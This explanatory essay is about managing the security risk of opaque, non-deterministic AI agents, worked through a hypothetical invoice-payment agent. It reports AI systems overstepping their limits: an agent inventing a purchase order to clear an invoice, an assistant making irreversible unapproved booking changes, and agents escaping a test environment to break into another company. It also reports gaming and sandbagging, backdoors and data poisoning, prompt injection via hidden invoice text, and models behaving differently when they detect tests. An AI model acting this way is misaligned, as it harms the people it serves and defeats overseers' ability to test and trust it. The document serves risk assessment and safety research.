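# Security risk management for opaque and non-deterministic AI systems

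## What security risk management assumes about a system

Security risk management is how an organisation works out what could harm its information systems, spends money on preventing the harms that matter most, and monitors the rest. It developed around conventional software, in which people write the instructions and other people can read them. AI models and the agents built on them differ from conventional software in ways that affect nearly every step of the procedure. These differences are easiest to see after working through an ordinary case.

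### The ordinary cycle

An organisation starts by listing its assets, which are the data, money, machines and services whose loss would hurt it. It names the threats to each asset and the weaknesses that would let a threat do damage. It then carries out the risk assessment, estimating how likely each harmful event is and how much damage it would do, and uses those estimates to choose safeguards. Safeguards rarely remove a risk entirely, so a manager with the necessary authority accepts what remains, called the residual risk, on the organisation's behalf. Staff then monitor the system, and the cycle starts again when something changes or the next review is due.

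The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a widely used publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides risk management into framing, assessing, responding to and monitoring risk. It defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, for instance by disclosing, altering or destroying data. A vulnerability is a weakness that the source of a threat could exploit. Likelihood combines the chance that a threat event starts with the chance that it then does damage, both over a stated period such as the next year. Analysts estimate likelihood from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets for attacks, and from historical evidence and other data for accidents. Risk is a function of likelihood and impact.

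The usual arithmetic is older. It appears in the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), which NIST's predecessor wrote for federal computer centres:

annual loss exposure = impact in dollars × occurrences per year

Suppose a company uses a conventional program to pay 20,000 invoices a year. The program reads each electronic invoice, matches it to a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account in a supplier file and adds the payment to a weekly run. The company worries about three events. The figures are illustrative.

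| Event | Cost each time | Times a year | Expected annual loss | Safeguard and its yearly cost | Annual loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief changes a supplier's bank details and diverts a payment | $60,000 | 1/3 | $20,000 | Phone the supplier before any change of details: $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Program pays an invoice twice | $400 | 25 | $10,000 | Better duplicate check: $2,000 | $2,000 |
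| Program is down for two days at month end | $15,000 | 1/5 | $3,000 | Standby server: $8,000 | $3,000 (company declines the server) |

The company spends $8,000 a year to reduce its expected annual loss from $33,000 to $9,000, and the finance director signs off on the remaining $9,000. These averages don't show how large each loss is or how often it occurs. The expected loss of $4,000 a year from diverted payments represents a single loss of $60,000 about every fifteen years, and the company has to be able to bear the full amount in the year it occurs.

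An estimate such as "once in three years" can come from ruling out frequencies that seem too high or too low. The National Bureau of Standards did this for almost the same problem, a payment system in which an insider could change a recipient's address and collect the cheques. Automated controls on the number and total value of cheques would miss this, since neither figure changes. The event had no recorded history, but it seemed more frequent than once in thirty years and much less frequent than once in ten days, which left once in three years or once in a hundred days. The analysts would choose the lower frequency if one or two hundred people knew of the weakness, and the higher if nearly a thousand did or if management tolerated some dishonesty.

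That is disciplined guesswork, and the Bureau thought an estimate within a factor of ten was good enough for most purposes. That accuracy is nearly enough in the example. The phone call still saves more than it costs if diverted payments are half as frequent as estimated, but not if they are a tenth as frequent.

### Four assumptions in the table

For the table to mean anything, four things have to hold, though neither guide sets them out as a list.

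Security risk management assumes that a company knows what it runs and can name the program, the version, the server, the supplier file and the people with accounts. The National Bureau of Standards relied on this knowledge. It conceded that no team could think of every harmful event, so it recommended going through the application systems and data files one by one, because their number is finite. A system missing from the list is left out of the assessment.

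People must also be able to inspect the causes of failure. Suppose the double payments happen because the program treats "INV-1042" and "INV1042" as different invoices. A programmer can find the line responsible, correct it and say which invoices the correction covers. That knowledge justifies recording a fall from 25 double payments a year to 5.

To test the corrected program, the company runs 500 old invoices through it, and the results are right. Nobody reruns them the next morning, because the same code, settings and data will produce the same results.

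Last, the company needs time to review and respond. It sends payments once a week, an accountant reads the list the day before, and a new version of the program comes out perhaps twice a year with notes on what has changed.

Conventional systems meet these conditions only in part, and they have not always been transparent. The hypothetical agency in the 1979 guideline restarts its operating system several times a week, and its staff usually do not find out why. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise and valid only for a time, and that adversaries change their targets and methods in response to safeguards.

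The agency with the failing operating system could still estimate its losses without understanding the cause, because it had a record of restarts and next month would probably resemble last month. An engineer who understands a mechanism can also estimate how often it will fail before it has any history. An organisation has trouble making such estimates when it has neither a stable history nor an understanding of causes.

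### The same job done by an agent

The company might now replace its program with an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text. A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. Here it is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot pay anybody by itself, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes it information and carries out actions on its behalf.

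An invoice arrives by email. The harness sends the model the company's standing instructions, the text of the invoice and a description of the available tools. The model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs, for example a request to look up purchase order 4471. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another tool call, perhaps to schedule the payment, and the loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished. People wrote the harness and can read it like any other program, but the model's output determines which tool is called next.

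The agent can process invoices that the old program would have rejected for their unfamiliar layout, such as a scanned letter in Portuguese. But it has this flexibility because the model chooses what action to take, which makes the entries in the loss table harder to justify.

If the agent pays an invoice twice, no line of code contains the faulty rule. An engineer can read the log, see which tool calls the model produced and add a sentence about duplicates to the instructions. But she cannot identify the cause inside the model or say which other invoices it affects. A duplicate check in the harness would help, and she could inspect it, but it would catch only the errors she had anticipated.

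Testing also provides weaker evidence. The agent may handle all 500 old invoices correctly on Monday and send one of them to the wrong cost centre on Tuesday, even though nothing has changed. A clean test is therefore only a sample of the agent's behaviour, and the company has to decide how large a sample it needs.

A more rigorous assessment does not solve this problem. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) object that different assessors reach different conclusions about the same AI system. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, they propose a fixed procedure. An assessor scores each safeguard from 0 to 3 on inspectable evidence such as configuration files and scan reports, and a program turns the scores into a rating of how feasible each attack technique is. The techniques come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They applied the procedure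 to five open-source projects. When they raised a selected set of safeguard scores to the maximum, the summary risk index fell from 198 to 184 in one project and from 324 to 266 in another, but the worst-case rating did not change because safeguards outside that set were still missing. The assessment is repeatable, since the same evidence under the same rules always gives the same rating, but the AI system's behaviour remains as variable as before. The ratings also apply only to a frozen snapshot of each project, and Huang and colleagues state that they do not estimate how often attacks will happen. A finance director could therefore use such a rating to compare two versions of the agent, but not to fill in the "times a year" column.

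The inventory also grows. The old program treated an invoice as data. It copied the amount from one field and the account number from another, and a sentence in the margin had no effect. The agent's model receives the invoice as text alongside the company's instructions, and text in the invoice can influence its output in the same way that the instructions do. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material that a model reads, to make the model act against its user's or operator's wishes. In effect, anyone who can send the company an invoice can add to its payment system's instructions, and no asset register lists those people. The register may also omit agents that staff have set up without approval.

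As for time, the company probably bought the agent so that invoices would no longer wait for the weekly run. If the agent pays each invoice within a minute of receipt, the accountant can no longer check payments the day before, unless somebody deliberately restores that step. The model's supplier may also replace it with a newer version between the company's annual reviews. The cost column becomes less reliable, as does the frequency column. The $60,000 figure assumed one diverted payment, but an agent that misreads a certain kind of invoice may misread every invoice of that kind on the same afternoon, so losses that the table treats as separate arrive together. NIST notes more generally that the worst case for a single risk may no longer cap the total when several risks materialise at once.

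Companies have always handed invoices to clerks, whom they could not inspect either, so an organisation can manage a component without being able to predict it. In its 1979 guideline, the National Bureau of Standards advised analysts to leave personal integrity out of the risk estimate, because nobody can know what pressures an employee is under at home or at work, and to return to it when choosing safeguards. It considered the best deterrent to be limiting what an employee could gain by dishonesty, and the second best to be the fear of getting caught. Limits on access carry over to AI agents better than deterrence does. A clerk who considers stealing has a job and a reputation to lose, and nobody has shown that the prospect of an audit restrains an agent in a comparable way. A clerk's mistakes are also limited by how fast one person can work, and an agent does not have that limit.

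### Attacks, and harm without an attacker

Two quite different stories can end with the invoice agent sending money where it should not go.

In one, a thief emails a PDF with a note in white type on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the record needs updating before payment. The model produces a tool call to update the record. The harness carries it out because the agent's account has permission to edit supplier records, and the payment goes to the thief. This is a security failure in the ordinary sense, because an adversary exploited a weakness. National cyber agencies treat it as a present danger. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026) gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions persuade an email-monitoring agent to download malware. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency,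 lists six agencies as backing the guidance: itself, the US National Security Agency, and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

In the other story, which involves no thief, a manager tells the agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. One invoice has no purchase order, so it fails the match. The agent has permission to create purchase orders because routine corrections require it, so it creates one that fits the invoice, matches the two and pays. Nobody has tampered with the model or the harness, and every permission is valid. The payment formally meets the rule that each payment must match an order, but the rule has not served its purpose because the agent created the order to fit the invoice.

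Something close to this has happened on a small scale. In August, ASD (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. ASD's account mentions no attacker and attributes the incident to misaligned goals and unintended behaviour. This single, second-hand case does not show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that the second story needs no far-fetched premises.

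Huang and colleagues reserve "security" for deliberate attacks and would class harm of this second kind, which is unintended, under "safety". Older practice is broader. NIST counts human error, equipment failure and accidents among the sources of threat, and its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) likewise includes harm from uncompromised models. The broader usage is more practical for an organisation that has to pay for the damage, provided it treats attacks and unintended failures separately when it estimates likelihood and picks safeguards. A filter that looks for hostile text in invoices may stop the thief's PDF, but it would not catch the invented purchase order, which involves no hostile text. A rule in the harness that no account may both create an order and pay against it would block the invented order but would not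 prevent the change to the bank details.

### What practitioners report

Most of the argument so far rests on how agents work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) contains the broadest collection of testimony from people who monitor AI systems in use. It covers monitoring, the last step of the cycle, for AI systems generally, with particular attention to generative ones.

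NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 invited experts from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 members of a NIST consortium. The reported total is over 250, though these figures add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. Alongside the workshops, the team expanded a literature review from 23 papers to 87, keeping those that described real monitoring or advanced the methods for it. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same themes.

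Five groups of challenges came up whatever the participants were monitoring for.

- Trusted methods and tools: practitioners lack accepted standards, methods that suit one use do not carry over to another, results from models vary, and monitoring can itself intrude on privacy or weaken security.
- Visibility and transparency: organisations cannot see directly into the properties of a model, and they have few settled ways of sharing information about incidents.
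- Pace of change: suppliers release new versions and features quickly, and human review does not scale with the number of users.
- Incentives and organisational culture: competition rewards speed, disclosure brings little benefit to whoever discloses, and paperwork delays studies, by months in one participant's account.
- Resource requirements: monitoring costs money, computing power and staff time, and people qualified to do it are hard to hire.

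The entries on methods, visibility and pace match the weak points of the invoice agent fairly well. Those on incentives and resources concern whether a company will pay for the work even where it is possible, which the four assumptions leave out. In 1979, when the systems under study changed far more slowly, the National Bureau of Standards had already named highly skilled staff as the main cost of a risk analysis.

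The material is good evidence of what the difficulties are, because people in different positions raised the same ones. The agreement between the workshops and the literature adds less support because the two sources are not independent. The centre's own experts supplied the papers from which the review started, and workshop participants suggested some of the later additions. The organisers of the smaller workshops also invited people for their knowledge of monitoring problems and asked them about gaps, barriers and concerns. This is a sensible way to collect problems, but it doesn't reliably show how serious they are. The material also dates from the first half of 2025, before many of the agents now in use existed.

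Above all, Rao and colleagues recorded practitioners' views and did not measure failures. Their charts show how many workshop excerpts and papers touch on a theme, and a theme can come up often because it is fashionable or easy to describe. For example, security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop discussion, but a company can't use that to predict whether attacks on its invoice agent will come once a year or once a week. It needs tests and operating records of the agent itself.

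## What inspection can and cannot reveal about a model

Before paying for tests, the company with the invoice agent would like to inspect it to find out, for instance, whether text in an invoice could ever lead the agent to change a supplier's bank details. With the old program, a programmer could answer that by reading the code that writes to the supplier file. The agent is opaque, which means that the company lacks a usable explanation of the agent's behaviour or the facts needed to produce one. This opacity has three separate causes, which call for different remedies.

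### Withheld, unreadable, or different under test

Some information about a model is available only to its supplier. A company that rents a model over the internet gets no copy of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output. Suppliers often also withhold the training data and any hidden instructions they add to each request. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information about safety tests rarely gives the exact test conditions or shows whether the developer softened or left out bad results.

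Access to a model's weights is of limited help in explaining its behavior. Suppose the company switches to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The company's engineer can now trace every multiplication between an invoice and a tool call. But there are billions of them, and none corresponds to a rule such as "never change bank details based on an email", so she still cannot read the model's reasons from its weights.

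Watching what the agent does instead of inspecting its internals may mislead the company. Some models can tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when they detect a test. If the agent handles invented invoices more carefully than real ones, the company's tests will understate its risk.

| Source of opacity | Contract | Audit | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
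| Supplier withholds facts | Can require test results, instructions and notice of changes | Can check facts too sensitive to publish | Can make confidential access safer |
| Nobody can read the weights as reasons | Can secure the weights, but not an explanation | Can apply the tools that exist | Has to produce better tools |
| Behaviour differs under test | Can secure operating records for comparison | Can compare tests with real use | Has to measure when recognition changes behaviour |

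The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that "black box" models should not be acceptable where agents make impactful decisions affecting the physical world, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. If the demand is for suppliers to disclose facts they withhold, a buyer can write it into a contract. But no supplier of a large language model can currently fully meet a demand for readable explanations of the model's outputs.

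### The argument from opacity

The case that opacity undermines risk assessment has five steps.

1. To assess a risk, an organisation needs a list of the ways in which a system can fail.
2. For ordinary software, inspection helps to supply that list.
3. For a model, inspection does not supply it.
4. Assessors of models therefore depend on testing.
5. Testing cannot cover all inputs.

It follows that the list for a model will have gaps, and that nobody can say how large they are.

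A list of possible failures is not always necessary. A long record of past failures can take its place, as with the agency whose computers kept restarting, and a company can cap a loss it has not foreseen, for instance by limiting how much the agent may pay in a day. But a new agent has no such record, and attackers look for failures that have not happened yet. Somebody has to think of those failures before they can be added to the loss table.

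Inspection of ordinary software is imperfect too, since programmers can read a faulty line many times without noticing the fault. But it does give them a reason to treat many inputs alike. Suppose a program sends every invoice above $10,000 to a manager. A programmer who has read the line of code that does this can test invoices for $10,001 and $50,000 and infer that one for $37,212 will also go to a manager. She needs this inference because tests cannot cover every input to ordinary software either. A program that reads two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

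A model that reads text as fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible inputs 100 fragments long. The number of inputs matters less than the engineer's lack of grounds for grouping them. If the agent handles a hundred Portuguese invoices correctly, the engineer cannot point to anything in the weights that guarantees it will handle the next one correctly. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024), auditors who can only send queries and read outputs have to guess which inputs are relevant, and their guesses bias the results.

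Tests can still help estimate how often the agent fails on invoices like those in the sample. They offer much less protection against an attacker, who can look for an invoice that makes the agent fail.

Researchers sometimes find hidden behaviour by looking inside a model, so it is too strong to say that inspection supplies no list of failure modes. But nobody can yet inspect a large language model and show that such a list is complete, and the argument depends only on this weaker claim.

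Companies already manage the risk from software and employees, although they can't read most of the software they buy or their employees' minds. Closed-source software differs from a model, however, because its vendor can read it. If the program pays an invoice twice, the vendor's programmers can find the line responsible and correct it, and an outside auditor could do the same under a confidentiality agreement. A model's supplier has all the weights, but they contain no such line to correct.

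Comparing a model to an employee is more accurate, since both may behave differently when they are being audited. But companies have long experience of how employees make mistakes and steal, and employees mostly don't share the same oddities. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw in those weights affects every agent that runs on them. A company can still limit what an agent is able to do, as it would with an insider, but it can't use those limits to estimate how often losses will occur.

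### Backdoors

The hardest models to assess are those in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Such a model passes testing unless a tester happens to include the trigger.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are out of reach of any practical test. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, here loan applications to approve or refuse. The firm is dishonest. It returns a classifier *h̃* that looks like the honest one, *h*, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any application *x* and make a slightly different one, *x′*, for which

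*h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*)

where +1 means approve and −1 means refuse. The firm could then charge rejected applicants for telling them which digits of the requested amount to alter.

The proof covers two situations. In one, the bank can only query the classifier. The backdoor relies on a digital signature, a string that a program can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier reverses the original classifier's answer when an application carries a valid signature and otherwise gives the same answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two differ. This kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier.

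In the other case, the bank has everything, including the weights and the training data. The firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the bank still cannot tell the altered classifier from an unaltered one, but they prove this only for two simple designs, a classifier that uses random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer.

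Both results assume that the trainer is malicious and, like much of cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. They rule out a general guarantee that enough testing will expose any backdoor. They do not show that any commercial language model contains a backdoor, and the result about full inspection does not extend to the many-layered networks now in use.

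Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider defences that work without detection. The bank could require proof that the firm ran the training correctly, though this takes more computation and does not help much if the firm also supplies the expertise. The bank could also train the classifier a little more itself, but the signature backdoor can survive that. Adding random noise to each application can disrupt a backdoor only if the bank knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input.

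Outsiders, as well as a dishonest supplier, can plant a backdoor in a model. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where outsiders can publish documents designed to create the backdoor, a practice known as data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an unrealistic number of documents for a large model. Researchers from the model developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption.

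In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

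The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues also tried poisoning at a later stage, when developers train a finished model further on selected examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

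Gibberish is easy to measure and fairly harmless, and an instruction to divert payments might be harder to implant. The models were also small by current standards. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Still, the study widens the range of possible attackers the company has to consider. Someone who got a few hundred web pages into a supplier's training data might later send the company an invoice containing the trigger, which no old invoice in its test set would include. Suppliers' withholding of training data matters because an auditor with access to it could at least search for such pages.

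### How well auditors find hidden behaviour

Most hidden behaviour will not be protected by cryptography. Researchers test how well people and tools can detect it by running auditing games, in which one group trains a model to behave in some undesirable way and another group tries to identify the behaviour.

Anthropic held an early audit exercise in 2025. Its researchers gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded its answers, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams with different access to the model searched for the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. This is good evidence that an audit can succeed against active concealment, but one model and four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck.

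Automated auditors did worse in the same game. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an agent tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and examining the model's internal activity. It found the objective in only 13% of attempts because it tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many such agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%.

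Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger set of targets from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each of the 56 versions had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess it. An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

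With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write varied openings, which the target continued as raw text, outside the usual format of user and assistant. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted and concealed the behaviour. The average across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

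These rates may overstate or understate how well auditors would do in practice. The investigator had ten guesses, and every model had a behaviour to find. The researchers had implanted each behaviour by narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than gradual development does. But the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the strongest models of 2026, and a better model might do more with the same tools.

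Auditing is harder when auditors must clear models that aren't hiding anything as well as catch those that are. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had been given odd but harmless habits. The auditing team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and internal activity and classified one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, in which the auditors could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

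Further training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored full performance in the sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging without first proving that it is present. They caution that results from one auditing team and ten models, including those in a practice round, cannot provide a general detection rate.

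### When the model recognises the test

In these games, the experimenters built the models to behave differently when tested. Commercial models can also detect signs of a test, such as a customer with an implausible name or a tool that returns inconsistent data.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

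Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures show only what models can recognise when prompted. Evidence conflicts on whether an agent in the middle of a task draws the same distinction or acts on it.

Some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress written signs that it had recognised a test. The model then took misaligned actions more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from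 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work very tentative, as it took a couple of days and covered a single task.

OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning suggests that misreading the test's purpose lowered their scores. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test concerned respect for warnings, compared with 22.8% when it thought it should resist planted instructions and so had reason to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

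In other studies, the effect is small or absent. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which behaviour differed by more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models, and another in which stated awareness of a test had little influence on behaviour.

The available results do not support any single correction for test bias, such as assuming that the agent misbehaves twice as often in use as in tests. An assessor would need to know the size and direction of the bias, and the results differ between models, between successive versions of the same model, and with what the model infers the test is measuring.

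Suppliers do not yet publish enough to show how recognising a test changes a particular model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's automated audit transcripts, an automated judge linked internal signs of test recognition to a choice the model made, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

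The invoice company can make its tests harder to tell apart from real work by using copies of real invoices in its production harness. But OpenAI has warned that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation, even one built from real conversations. Monitoring the agent at work avoids the artificial setting, but it can catch only behaviour that leaves a trace somebody knows how to recognise.

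### Interpretability and written reasoning

Interpretability researchers try to translate a model's internal activity into terms people can understand. One tool, the probe, is a simple formula they fit to the activity to flag a property such as deception. Another, the sparse autoencoder, splits the activity into features that people can label.

Interpretability tools sometimes help an investigator find what chatting with a model does not reveal. One of the AuditBench models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator discovered it in one of 16 runs by chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. With each of two tools that only generated varied prompts, the investigator discovered it in 15 of 16 runs. Across all five types of interpretability tool, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on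 the models that were easiest to audit. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the investigator's success by between three and four percentage points.

Taylor and colleagues found something similar with probes, which correctly pointed to one sandbagging model on many tasks but also wrongly flagged models that were not sandbagging and had habits such as overusing double negatives. An assessor can therefore use interpretability to add entries to a list of failure modes, but should check each entry by other means. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence than finding something.

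Reading a model's written reasoning is an easier way to inspect it. Many models produce intermediate text before they answer or act. An engineer who wants to know why the agent changed a bank account can look there first. Hsu and Arnesen needed this kind of text to sort their results by each model's interpretation of what the test was about. But a model's output can depend on something that the text never mentions.

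*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe results with written responses in six open-weight models. Probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations in every model, scoring above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no written sign that it had recognised a test, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the response would contain one. Part of this gap may arise because the probes could be detecting differences in style between test questions and casual chat. Even so, written signs give only a minimum estimate of how often models recognise tests, and the true figure could be much higher.

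Outsiders can often read less of a model's reasoning than its developer can. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* notes that its researchers had limited access to the reasoning text of most models they studied. Methods for detecting when a model recognises a test without saying so are at an early stage. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave a marker when it recognises a test, so that researchers can try their methods on known cases.

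### Access for outside assessors

In 2024, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access, which let them send queries and read outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that year that this was insufficient. Auditors with white-box access to the weights and internal activity can run stronger attacks and train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. Auditors can also trace problems to their source and choose better tests if they have what the paper called outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

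*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the black-box audit as a necessary minimum. It observes that an AI system is easy to query repeatedly, that the method works whatever is inside the system, and that the results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice. The last point holds only if the model behaves the same way in an audit as it does in use, and evaluation awareness has since weakened it.

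AuditBench also complicates the case for deeper access, because its most successful tools did not examine the model's internals. Those tools still needed more than chat access, since the auditor had to be able to write the start of the model's answer or submit raw text. The case for access to training data and internal documents is stronger than the case based on current interpretability tools, because an auditor needs no new science to search training data for poisoned pages or to ask which tests a developer ran but did not report.

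Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An audit can go out of date within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding remains valid.

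The most ambitious arrangement so far is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two trials by METR, which evaluates AI models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

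The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments. Illinois will require large developers to commission an annual independent audit of their compliance with the state's rules, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to use independent evaluators. The trials at Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with agents that the developers ran themselves. A company that buys a model can learn from a published assessment how carefully its supplier works, but it still has to find out how the model behaves with the company's own invoices, tools and permissions.

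## Why the same request can produce different behaviour

When the company tests the agent on its own invoices, the agent may schedule payment of an invoice on one run and hold the same invoice for review on the next. Some of this variation arises while the model generates text, some on the supplier's servers and some in the company's own systems. The company can remove part of it, but doing so has drawbacks.

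### Sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. The decoder, which is ordinary software, then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next token.

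Suppose the agent's next word has to be "pay" or "hold", with scores of 2 and 1. The probability of "pay" is then

- at *T* = 1: e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73
- at *T* = 0.5: e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) = 54.60 / (54.60 + 7.39) = 0.88

The decoder draws a number between 0 and 1 and produces "pay" if the number is below the probability of "pay". A draw of 0.80 produces "hold" at the higher temperature and "pay" at the lower one, although the model and its scores are the same. Lowering the temperature makes the decoder choose the highest-scoring word, here "pay", more often, so if the invoice is fraudulent and the correct word is "hold", the agent will be wrong more often.

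A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software always picks the token with the highest score. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw.

Even sampling is repeatable in principle. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) shows that two copies of a model with the same input, software and seed will produce the same text, provided the arithmetic gives identical results each time. Some suppliers let customers set a seed but describe repeatability as best-effort, because the machines behind the service can change.

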